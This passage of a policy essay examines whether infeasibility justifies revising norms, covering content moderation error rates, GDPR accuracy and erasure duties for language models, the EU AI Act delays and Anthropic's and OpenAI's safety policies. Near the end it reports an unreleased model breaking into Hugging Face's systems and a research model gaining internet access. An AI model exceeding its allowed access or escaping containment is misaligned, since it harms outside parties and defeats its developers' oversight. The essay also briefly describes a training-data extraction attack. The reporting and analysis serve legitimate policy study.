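Judging the whole system this way is more honest than promising to get every post right, but an average doesn't show who the errors affect. A filter that wrongly removes only 0.01 per cent of acceptable posts might still remove a third of those in which gay men use a reclaimed slur.

McKenna and Hartzog (2026) argue in *Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law* that scale can also create harms that a count of errors leaves out. They distinguish cases where "scale is more", meaning the same harm happens more often, from cases where "scale is different", meaning a new kind of harm appears. One of their examples comes from Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who study automated decisions about jobs and credit. Individual employers are arbitrary in different ways, so one may accept an applicant whom another rejects, but a widely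 used algorithm rejects the same person everywhere. Similarly, one moderator may understand a speaker whom another misunderstands, but a shared classifier will probably make the same mistake on every platform that uses it.

McKenna and Hartzog accept that even a rare error will occur if a system repeats an operation often enough. They recommend that lawmakers "start with scale" instead of reasoning outward from a single case. They also want lawmakers to be more cautious before a technology spreads and to review their rules periodically, because people may come to depend on a tool before anyone understands its effects. This fits the history of Content ID. Platforms received so many copyright notices that they had a strong incentive to automate, and the resulting systems also block some legitimate uses.

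Douek's approach helps a platform choose between thresholds, while McKenna and Hartzog's makes it easier to ask whether the platform should have automated the decision at all. They use moderation only as an example, though, and do not establish how much error a law should tolerate. A regulator who made platforms check every post before publication would prevent many harms, but would also delay urgent news and block posts that moderators had no time to read.

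### Which of the changes were justified

The four tests for separating justified revision from erosion lead to different verdicts on these cases. On the first test, nobody can moderate billions of posts without error, so a norm requiring this would have to change. Checking what a filter flags is much more feasible. In the example above, the low threshold flags about 1.1 million posts a day. At thirty seconds each, reviewing them would take roughly 9,100 hours, or about 1,140 people working eight-hour shifts. The reviewers would need to cover many languages, and some posts would take much longer than thirty seconds, but the largest platforms can afford several times as many reviewers.

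The second test favours YouTube, which did not cause the pandemic, although it did choose over-removal. Platforms have a weaker case when they cite the volume of posts, because they built services that publish immediately and they profit from growth. Their responsibility for their size is a reason to expect them to spend some of that profit on review, but not a reason to make the services smaller, because users want them.

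The third test requires separate comparisons for speakers and for the people whom speech can hurt. Meta's higher threshold probably served speakers better, since Meta reported fewer mistakes. Its effect on targets of harassment is uncertain, but the small rise in bullying on Facebook is a reason for concern. Facebook's 2009 rules also had mixed results. They treated most users more consistently but gave less protection to someone who received a threat that didn't specify a time or place.

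On the fourth test, the CJEU gave public reasons and applied legislation that elected representatives had helped to make. Meta also announced its changes openly, but it wrote the rules, chose the filters and measured the results itself. It could make its measurements more credible by continuing to check a sample of posts against the rules it had in December 2024. Outsiders could then see whether harassment had stayed at the same level or Meta had only stopped counting some of it.

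## Privacy law: accuracy, erasure and personal data inside models

Meta can rewrite its own speech rules, but not the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). An AI company that falls short of the GDPR has to persuade regulators, judges or legislators to require less. Since 2023, companies have argued that language models cannot do some of what the law requires, and a proposed EU law now includes a version of that argument.

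In 2024 a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. He had never been accused of a crime, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. The Vienna privacy organisation noyb took his case to Norway's data protection authority in March 2025.

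### What the GDPR demands

Under the GDPR, personal data must be accurate, and a company must take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data. People also have a right to rectification, which lets them demand corrections. In some circumstances they can have their data erased, such as when a company had no lawful ground for using the data, though there are exceptions for freedom of expression and other interests.

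Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as information about someone's health, religion, politics or sex life. Companies may not process it unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. If software alone makes a decision that seriously affects someone, that person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The words "every reasonable step" leave room for arguments about cost, but the right to rectification has no such limit. The omission was probably deliberate, because the GDPR's drafters included an exception for "disproportionate effort" in the neighbouring duty to tell all recipients of the data about the correction.

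### How personal data get into a model

A developer trains a language model by having it predict the next piece of a text, then adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. In simplified form, one step is:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η ∇L(x(t), w(t))

Here w(t) is the set of weights before the step, and x(t) is the text. L measures the prediction error, ∇L gives the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η scales the adjustment. If the developer later deletes x(t) from its files, the weights do not change. Subtracting the old adjustment does not remove the text's influence, because every later step started from weights that x(t) had already changed.

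A model retains little of most texts it is trained on, but it can memorise some word for word, especially those that occur many times. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021) that GPT-2 would reproduce more than 600 passages of its training text, some containing names, phone numbers and email addresses. Two years later, Milad Nasr and colleagues told ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually began to output training data instead, and they collected over 10,000 passages for about $200.

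In Holmen's case, by contrast, presumably no one had written that he had killed his children, so there was no record to delete. The model had combined some true details with a common kind of crime story. To correct the error, OpenAI would have to change the model's output about him no matter how a user phrases the question.

### Retraining, unlearning and filters

Developers have several ways to respond to a request, and they do quite different things.

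| Method | Effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the record | Removes the record's influence | Costs a full training run, and other documents may contain the same information |
| Approximate unlearning | Adjusts the weights so that the model stops giving the information | Others can often recover the information |
| Output filter | Blocks certain answers and leaves the weights alone | Can block true statements and people with the same name |
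| Web search | Lets the model answer from current pages | The model may not search, or the pages may be wrong |

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove a record's influence from a trained model. It is exact if the result is statistically indistinguishable from a model trained without the record. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a way to achieve this with less computation than retraining on all the remaining data. A developer splits the training data into, say, twenty parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. To remove a record, the developer retrains only the model whose part contained it. But models trained on a twentieth of the data are weaker, and developers of large language models normally train a single model on everything.

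Approximate methods are much cheaper, but tests published in 2024 and 2025 were discouraging. Weijia Shi and colleagues compared eight of them in *MUSE* (2024). Most stopped the model from reciting the targeted text, but only one avoided severe leaks of information about what was in the training data. The methods also tended to make the model generally worse, and they worked poorly when removal requests came one after another, as they would at a company with millions of users.

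Models often retain information after unlearning is meant to have removed it. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that models that stayed useful after unlearning kept on average 21 per cent of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. The figure rose to 83 per cent after quantisation, a routine way of shrinking a model by rounding its weights. Unlearning had changed the weights only slightly, and rounding reversed many of the changes. When Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the facts they had supposedly lost, the models recovered most of their accuracy on related facts left out of the retraining.

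Better results have taken more computing. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Bruce Lee and colleagues trained a partly scrambled copy of a model to imitate the version that had undergone unlearning. The copy resisted recovery of the unlearned material about as well as a model retrained from scratch, and took 60 to 80 per cent as much computing.

Developers can also try to prevent memorisation during training. Google trained VaultGemma, released in 2025, with differential privacy, which limits how much any one passage can affect the weights. Google found no detectable memorisation, but the model performed only about as well as models trained without differential privacy five years earlier. So a company can build a language model that keeps very little personal data if it accepts that the model will be much less capable.

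### OpenAI's replies to noyb

Noyb filed its first complaint against OpenAI in April 2024 because ChatGPT kept giving the wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date. It could block answers to prompts containing the person's name, but that would block everything else about him too. Maartje de Graaf, a lawyer at noyb, said that "the technology has to follow the legal requirements, not the other way around".

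Italy's data protection authority had already accepted part of OpenAI's argument. It blocked ChatGPT in the spring of 2023. One condition for lifting the ban was that OpenAI let people correct false information about themselves, or have it erased if correction was technically unfeasible. When the authority let the service return, it noted OpenAI's statement that correction was impossible for the time being. In practice, Italians could have false information about them left out of ChatGPT's answers, but could not have it corrected.

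European regulators then jointly took a harder line. In May 2024, a task force of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, reported that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance" with the GDPR. It noted that companies must consider data protection when they design a system. It also said that warning users about mistakes was useful but did not satisfy the duty of accuracy. The report was preliminary and did not bind any court.

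Blocking a person's name is a crude remedy for false claims about them. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-response whenever it had to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue because ChatGPT said he was guilty in a bribery scandal that he had helped expose. The block kept ChatGPT from repeating the libel, but it also kept it from naming him as someone who exposed the scandal, or from naming anyone else called Brian Hood.

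By the time of Holmen's complaint, OpenAI had a better remedy, because ChatGPT could now search the web. OpenAI told reporters that the complaint concerned an older version without search, and noyb agreed that the newer version no longer called him a murderer. Noyb objected that the false story might still be inside the model. That is possible, but OpenAI cannot easily find a tendency to invent a crime, let alone prove that it is gone, because the tendency is not stored as a sentence. If the GDPR is meant to stop people from being judged on false information, what users see matters more than what remains in the model. OpenAI would still have to show that the answer stays right when the search finds nothing.

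### Do the weights contain personal data?

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that a language model does not store personal data. The model breaks text into fragments and keeps only mathematical relations between them, which in the authority's view contain no information about any particular person. Holding a copy of a model would then fall outside the GDPR, and nobody could demand that a developer erase or correct the weights. People could still assert their rights over what they typed in and over any output about them. The authority added that if a developer had trained a model unlawfully, this would not make it unlawful for somebody else to use it.

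This thesis is attractive in practice because a town hall that runs a downloaded model cannot retrain it, and the people whose data matter most, like Holmen, usually worry about the output. It also rests on what counts as personal data, not only on what is feasible. But it would remove the duties that developers find hardest to perform, and its factual premise is weak. If a phone number comes out of the weights intact, it must in some sense have been in them. The authority anticipated this objection and said that such attacks might take disproportionate effort, but that is hard to reconcile with the extraction of 10,000 passages for $200.

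In December 2024, the EDPB rejected the general claim that AI models trained on personal data are anonymous. Its Opinion 28/2024, which Ireland's regulator had asked for, says that this depends on the case. A model is anonymous only if the chances of extracting personal data about people in the training set and of obtaining such data through ordinary queries are both insignificant. Regulators should consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, and the developer has to supply evidence that the model is anonymous. If training was unlawful, a regulator may order the developer to erase the data concerned or, where necessary, the model itself.

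The opinion does not put a number on "insignificant", so developers cannot be sure in advance whether a model will pass the test. Still, it gives them a reason to reduce memorisation, because a model that passes is outside the GDPR. Under the Hamburg thesis, models would have been outside the GDPR whether or not developers reduced memorisation.

Courts have since reached different conclusions. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a copyright case brought by the music-rights society GEMA. It held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs and so contained copies of them. Copyright and privacy law use different definitions, but the finding makes it harder to argue that a model's weights contain only relations between fragments of text.

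The higher regional court in Cologne was more accommodating in May 2025, when it refused to stop Meta from training AI on its adult users' public posts. Those posts inevitably mention other people's illnesses and religions. The judges reasoned that the ban on processing sensitive data would apply to these third parties only once they asked for removal. The ruling was provisional and made in urgent proceedings, but it narrows the ban by requiring each person to invoke it, and most of the people mentioned will never know that they can.

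### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws, with a separate part that changes the AI Act. In its *Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* (2025), the Commission promised cheaper compliance that would still deliver "on the same objectives". The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework (Digital Omnibus)* gives an initial estimate that the whole package would save at least €5 billion by 2029.

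**The definition of personal data.** The Council of the EU's *Comments from MS on Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) sets out the Commission's text next to Germany's comments. Under that text, information would no longer count as personal for an organisation that "cannot identify the natural person" concerned by any means it is reasonably likely to use. This would hold even if a later recipient might be able to identify the person.

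Suppose a hospital replaces the names in its patients' notes with codes, keeps the key and sells the notes to an AI developer. If the developer has no realistic way to find out who the patients are, it could train on the notes without complying with the GDPR, though the hospital would still have to comply.

The Commission presented this as a clarification of existing case law. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the CJEU held that coded data need not be personal for everyone who receives them. But under the court's rulings, data can be personal for the company that passes them on if the recipient can identify people. The Commission's second sentence seems to remove that possibility. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (quoted in White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).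 The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the change would decide "whether the GDPR applies at all" and so weaken every other right.

Anyone relying on codes faces a further difficulty. Language models are good at inferring who wrote a text, or at least where the writer lives and works, so data that nobody could link to a person in 2020 may be easy to link now. Under the existing definition, better tools bring more data within the law, which makes this one of the few areas where improving technology automatically makes the norm stricter.

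Infeasibility matters most for leftover sensitive data, because nobody can collect a large part of the web without picking up diagnoses, confessions and party memberships. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* says that, on a strict reading, the GDPR would make large-scale AI training "permanently unlawful".

The Commission therefore proposed an exception for developing and operating AI. A company must take measures to avoid collecting sensitive data and must remove any it still finds in its datasets or model. If removal "requires disproportionate effort", the company must instead protect the data "from being used to produce outputs" and from reaching third parties. According to the accompanying recital, the exception is meant to avoid hindering AI disproportionately, taking into account developers' ability to identify and remove such data. The recital's main example of disproportionate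 effort is having to re-engineer the model. The exception does not cover companies that need sensitive data for their purpose.

AK EUROPA (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, considered the existing rules sufficient and saw no need for any such privilege. According to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, the EU's data protection authorities opposed the new definition in their joint opinion of February 2026, but on the privilege they asked only for a clearer scope.

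The Commission also wanted the GDPR to state explicitly that companies may train AI on personal data without consent if they have a legitimate interest that people's interests do not outweigh. In return, people would get an unconditional right to object. Regulators already accepted legitimate interest as a possible basis for such training, so the right to object was the more important change.

### What the governments changed

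The Council, which represents the member states, first removed or narrowed much of this. It dropped the new definition early in 2026. An explanatory note from April, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), limited the sensitive-data exception to "incidental and residual" processing and removed the article on legitimate interests. The Council argued that the article added nothing, that the GDPR should not single out a technology, and that an unconditional right to object might be technically difficult to put into practice. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that a revised draft in May excluded users' prompt data from the exception.

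Some people thought the governments had gone too far. In the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026), Denmark complained that it was "difficult to see any real simplification" left for AI. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argued that regulators' "maximalist readings" of the GDPR had made reform necessary, and that the Council was giving the same regulators more power. On that view, the Omnibus would restore a sensible norm instead of eroding one. The argument has some force for coded data, where the CJEU had rejected the strictest reading.

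The position that the EU Council agreed on 21 October 2026 restores the legitimate-interest article under a new number, contrary to Agence Europe's earlier headline, *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that companies would still have to weigh their interests against people's rights. noyb's *AI* argues instead that the text automatically treats the companies' interest as overriding, and calls this "digital expropriation". KIberblick's reading fits the text's reference to the GDPR's ordinary balancing test better, although an express mention of AI may well encourage judges to find for the company.

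The article came back without the unconditional right to object. The Council's text refers instead to the GDPR's existing right, under which a company can refuse an objection if it has compelling grounds. Noyb fairly points out that this right would apply anyway. People would lose nothing they had before, but companies would get the clarification without the safeguard the Commission had attached to it. Technical difficulty was one of the reasons given for resisting that safeguard.

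The October text keeps the three steps for sensitive data. KIberblick says the last one applies where deletion is technically impossible, which sounds narrower than the "disproportionate efforts" in the May draft. The text leaves the definition of personal data unchanged but adds an article under which coded data are not personal for a third party who cannot identify anyone. If that party passes the data to someone who can, the GDPR applies again. This is considerably closer to the case law than the Commission's wording was.

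None of this is law as of December 2026. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, and that the Parliament expects to settle its own in February. noyb's *Ranking* counts more than 1,000 amendments on privacy proposed by members of the Parliament. The institutions can negotiate a final text only after the Parliament has agreed its position.

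### Google Spain and the search engines

The EU has had a similar dispute before. In 1998 a Spanish newspaper printed notices of an auction of Mario Costeja González's property to pay his social security debts. More than a decade later, the notices still appeared in Google searches for his name, although he had long since settled the matter. He asked for them to be removed.

Google argued that it merely indexed other people's pages and was not responsible for the personal data in them. The Advocate General, who advises the CJEU's judges, agreed in 2013. He warned that otherwise search engines would automatically break the law whenever they indexed a page containing sensitive data, which he considered absurd. The same reasoning now supports the exception for AI.

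In *Google Spain* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice held that a search engine is responsible for what it does with personal data, and that people can have links removed from the results for their own name, even if the linked page is lawful. Google put a request form online within weeks and received about 12,000 requests on the first day. A study by Theo Bertram and colleagues, several of them at Google, counted requests covering 3.2 million web addresses in the first five years. Google's staff reviewed requests individually and agreed to remove fewer than half of the addresses. Many people think Google should not be the one balancing privacy against free expression, but its record shows that a search engine can handle these requests.

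The norm held partly because the judges did not demand the impossible. Google never had to erase the newspaper's page or find every outdated notice itself. In *GC and Others v CNIL* (2019), the CJEU confirmed that the ban on processing sensitive data applies to search engines, but only within the limits of their powers and capabilities, and in practice only after someone makes a request. The Cologne judges applied this reasoning to Meta.

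The comparison is less favourable to AI developers than it looks. A search engine points to a page somebody else published, so a person can find the page and ask for its removal from the results, but a training set is usually secret. Google can also drop one link and leave the rest, whereas OpenAI's name filter removed everything. *Google Spain* does support a duty that begins with a request, provided that people can find out what a system says about them and get that particular claim removed.

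### Explaining a credit score

The second case concerns automated decisions. A mobile phone operator refused a woman in Austria, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because software at the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. When she asked how the rating was produced, the agency said little, citing trade secrets.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that a woman scored by a credit agency was entitled to know the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Giving her a complicated formula she could not understand, or a description of every computing step, would not meet this requirement. Telling her how much different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the agency believed an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it had to show the information to a regulator or court, which would decide what she could see.

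The judges therefore required companies to explain even complex systems, but did not require explanations that only a mathematician could use. A company can give such an explanation even if nobody can follow the system's workings, because it can change the inputs and run the system again. This takes more work for a language model, because the company would have to vary the wording as well as the facts. But a benefits agency would not comply with the ruling if its model misread a claimant's rent and it sent her a plausible letter about her savings, because her savings were not what the system actually applied.

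The Omnibus could weaken this right indirectly. People ask for such explanations through the GDPR's right of access, and the Commission's proposal would let companies refuse access requests that abuse the law "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A company might argue that CK wanted a phone contract, not data protection. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) reports a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the proposal would weaken employees' data rights. Uber drivers, for example, have used access requests in disputes about their work. The Council's position still makes it easier to refuse unfounded or excessive requests, though it is not yet clear by how much.

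### Which duties need to change

Developers probably cannot comply with the law on sensitive data if it requires a web-sized dataset with no trace of anyone's illness. Filters miss things, and people reveal their health in phrases that no list of terms would catch. A developer could use only small, carefully checked collections, but the resulting model would be far less useful. Some exception is therefore reasonable. The case for dropping the duty of accuracy is much weaker. OpenAI said in 2024 that it could not correct a date of birth, but within a year web search had given it a way to correct many answers. It could also have had ChatGPT decline to make claims about private individuals' crimes when it had no source. If a legislature had rewritten the duty of accuracy to fit the 2024 model, it would have done so just before accuracy became easier to achieve.

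The second test, who caused the inability, exposes a flaw in the phrase "disproportionate effort". The more a company spends on training one indivisible model, the more it costs to remove anything from it, and the weaker the company's duty to do so becomes. Developers chose that design, often after the GDPR was in force. The Commission's text helps by requiring preventive measures throughout a model's life, but the effort of removal still depends on when somebody measures it.

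Suppose a training run costs $100 million and 10,000 people ask for removal in a year. Retraining after each request would cost $1 trillion, which is plainly disproportionate. But developers train new models regularly anyway. If it costs $50 to find each person's records and leave them out of the next run, the total is $500,000, or 0.5% of the cost of that run. Legislators could make the exception temporary by letting a company rely on a filter until its next model and requiring removal then. People's data would still stay in the old weights for some months, and documents that the search missed would end up in the new training data.

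On the third test, an output filter serves much of the law's purpose as long as the company keeps the weights to itself, and far less if it publishes them. The developers of Apertus, an open Swiss model from 2025, ask users to download a new filter every six months that reflects deletion requests. But a user who wants the deleted information can leave the filter off. For published weights, protecting data "from being disclosed" would therefore have to mean removing the data before release, or at least testing that nobody can extract it with reasonable effort.

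The Omnibus does best on the fourth test because elected legislators will decide, after a year of public argument during which the Council has already withdrawn the most sweeping change. This process is far more open than adding a name filter that users discovered by accident. Its main defect is that the Commission skipped a full impact assessment, so the Parliament will have to decide how much effort is disproportionate without official figures for what removal costs.

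## Rules made for AI: the EU AI Act and the laboratories' safety commitments

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, and the safety policies that AI companies write for themselves were both written with AI in mind. Legislators and companies could ask what AI systems were able to do before deciding what to require, which ought to leave less to correct later. But this also lets companies argue that a requirement is infeasible while the wording is still open, and some of these norms changed before anyone had to comply with them.

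### "Free of errors and complete"

The AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 10 covers the data that developers use to train and test these systems. The Commission's April 2021 proposal required the data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". The adopted version, as given on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires it to be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's intended purpose.

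The member states asked for the phrase "to the best extent possible" in the position they agreed in the Council in December 2022. The Parliament wanted data that were "appropriately vetted for errors", a draft wording quoted in *Preparing for the EU AI Act Data Governance* by the law firm Baker Botts. The final text combines the Council's phrase with the Parliament's "sufficiently representative".

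The change was probably right, because nobody could have met the original wording taken literally. Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated in 2021 that an average of at least 3.3 per cent of labels were wrong across the test sets of ten widely used datasets. Some data has no agreed correct label, as when two radiologists disagree about a mammogram. Because every developer would have broken the rule, regulators could also have chosen whom to punish.

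The new wording leaves open what counts as "possible". Suppose a company trains a hiring tool on 50,000 old applications, only 400 of them from people over 60. The company may say it has no other records, but it could pay for more data or tell employers not to use the tool on older applicants. If regulators consider only the data the company already owns, Article 10 will require little more than it has already done. The Parliament's version would have been easier to enforce in one respect, since an inspector can check whether somebody vetted the data. The adopted article partly makes up for this by requiring developers to identify gaps in their data that prevent compliance, and ways to address them. A company that has recorded the shortage of older applicants cannot easily claim later that it didn't know about it.

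The 2021 wording never had legal force, so nobody lost an existing protection. Elected legislators made the change in public and kept the article's purpose. The change therefore does well on all four tests for separating justified revision from erosion, as long as regulators don't interpret "possible" as "convenient".

### The delay of the high-risk duties

No developer has yet had to comply with Article 10. The high-risk duties were due to apply to stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, from 2 August 2026, and to AI built into regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, in the same package as its changes to the GDPR. The amendments are now in force, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, a delay of sixteen months, and 2 August 2028 for products, a delay of twelve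 months.

The main reason was that technical standards were late. A company that follows an official European standard can presume it complies with the part of the Act the standard covers. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the EU wanted companies to have the standards and guidelines before the duties began. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that companies had worried about the August date for the same reason.

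This is a weaker claim than saying companies cannot meet the duties. Without a standard, the maker of a hiring tool can still check its data, keep records and test whether the tool rejects older people more often. But it can't be certain that a regulator will accept its methods, and it may have to redo the work if the eventual standard requires different ones. That is a fair reason to give companies more time, or to be lenient toward one that made an honest attempt, but not to require less once the standards exist.

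Companies also did not cause most of the delay, although many of the experts who draft such standards work for them. The Commission had proposed that the duties start some months after it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, and no later than the dates that are now law. The Parliament and the Council instead agreed on a "fixed timeline", in the words of *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council statement republished by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Companies can plan around fixed dates, but the duties will not start sooner even if the standards are finished early.

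The effects of the delay will last longer than sixteen months, because a transitional rule in the Act exempts most systems already on the market when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly. An employer could buy a hiring tool in 2027 and use it for years without the developer ever having to meet Article 10. The delay increases the number of such tools and gives developers a reason to release them before the deadline.

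Other parts of the package made the Act stricter or easier to comply with. Legislators added a ban on AI practices that generate non-consensual intimate images. They also widened the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This makes compliance easier without reducing developers' obligations, because a company can't find out whether its tool rejects disabled applicants more often if it doesn't know who is disabled. The text from the Council of the EU (2026) allows limits on the Act's requirements where product-safety law already imposes similar ones, "while preserving the level of protection". That condition is close to the third test.

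So far, the EU has postponed the norm without narrowing it. A second postponement would be harder to defend, especially if companies had failed to prepare because they expected it. The standards could narrow the duties without a vote in Parliament. For instance, a standard might accept a data set if a random sample contained fewer than 5 per cent errors. The 400 older applicants make up less than 1 per cent of the hiring data, so the data set could pass even if all their records were wrong.

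### What Anthropic changed in 2026

AI companies made their own promises about catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The company described these safeguards as "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning".

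Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The main differences between version 2.2 and version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), are these:

| | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong safeguards for dangerous models | A condition of training and deployment | Partly company plans, partly recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic does not promise to follow alone |
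| If the safeguards are not ready | Use equally protective interim measures, or else withdraw the model or pause training | Delay promised only in some competitive situations |
| If a competitor goes ahead without safeguards | Anthropic might lower its own and would acknowledge the risk | No promise to delay |
| Reporting | Summaries of safety reports when a model is deployed | Risk Reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

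Anthropic (2026) gave infeasibility as one reason for the change. It said it had introduced its existing safeguards at reasonable cost, but that those for more capable models might be "outright impossible to implement without collective action". For example, it cited a report on protecting a model's weights from theft, in which the research organisation RAND describes the highest of five security levels as "currently not possible".

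Anthropic could still have kept its old commitment, because the commitment was conditional and the company could always have complied by not training or deploying the model. The example overstates the difficulty, since the new policy's own industry recommendations call for security at roughly RAND's fourth level for the most capable systems.

Anthropic's argument about competitors is stronger. It argues that if one developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. On this view, Anthropic could pause, but pausing would make the world less safe. If that is true, a duty to pause alone would defeat its own purpose. But Anthropic acknowledged that "this situation has not yet arisen", and a footnote in the 2025 policy already allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed, or was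 about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones. In the new policy, Anthropic gives up the general commitment before that has happened.

The remaining commitment depends on other companies. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence of being well ahead, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has the risk under control. Suppose Anthropic is level with three rivals, two of which have excellent safeguards. If the third is careless, Anthropic is released from its promise. Anthropic clarified in April that it could still choose to pause, but it did not commit to doing so.

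Anthropic rejected the less honest option of defining the safeguards for future models so loosely that it was sure to comply, which it said would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Publishing the fuller norm as a recommendation also made it easier for outsiders to see how far the company falls short. If the argument from competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside oversight body, must approve the risk report.

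### Was it a promise?

Critics mostly objected that Anthropic had gone back on its word. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments, and asked, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" The research organisation GovAI, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. But it worried that other companies might use the update as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

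In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defender of the change conceded that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible. A critic replied that Anthropic employees had described the policy to him that way more than a dozen times and had told him to hold the company to it.

The 2025 footnote makes it hard to argue that the written policy was unconditional, but people who heard the employees' assurances had reason to rely on more than the text. Everyone knows a legislature can repeal its laws, whereas somebody who makes a promise normally needs the other person's consent to be released from it. Anthropic could not have asked for the consent of everyone who had relied on the policy, but it could have kept the old commitment until a competitor triggered the exception.

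Anthropic has also made many smaller changes, some loosening its commitments and others tightening them. In 2024 it completed a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing, according to its log of updates (Anthropic, 2026). In February 2026 Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level researcher, so it published a report on the risk that its newest model might sabotage the company's work, even though it had concluded that the model was below the threshold.

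Anthropic has changed its threshold for much faster AI research more than once. In February 2026, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. The July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4, clarifies that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools speed up research dramatically but overall progress stays constant because other sources have slowed. Anthropic argues that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, which is a reasonable aim, but the company both builds and measures the models and redefines the threshold as they approach it.

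### Why OpenAI's rules became stricter

In 2025, OpenAI added an exception similar to Anthropic's to its safety rules, which allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. But in 2026 it mostly tightened its rules. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

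During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Meanwhile, OpenAI's tests of another model, Astra, suggested that it might have Critical hacking abilities. OpenAI told Axios that it could not rule this out and would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

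On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. It had paused training for about two weeks and put its largest run on hold. It also made a new kind of monitoring mandatory for training its most capable models, aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. In September it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level.

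These measures did not prevent another incident. After a research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the stricter rules that followed. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must also review a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

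Several things probably strengthened the norms. The break-in harmed an identifiable company, which could complain much more easily than a debtor who never learns that a program used the wrong test of hardship. OpenAI had also defined the Critical level before Astra existed, so it was not choosing a threshold with a finished product waiting for release. A model that escapes its developer's control is also dangerous to the developer. Outside pressure may have helped, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that AI companies faced growing scrutiny after such incidents. We cannot separate these causes with evidence from one company in one year.

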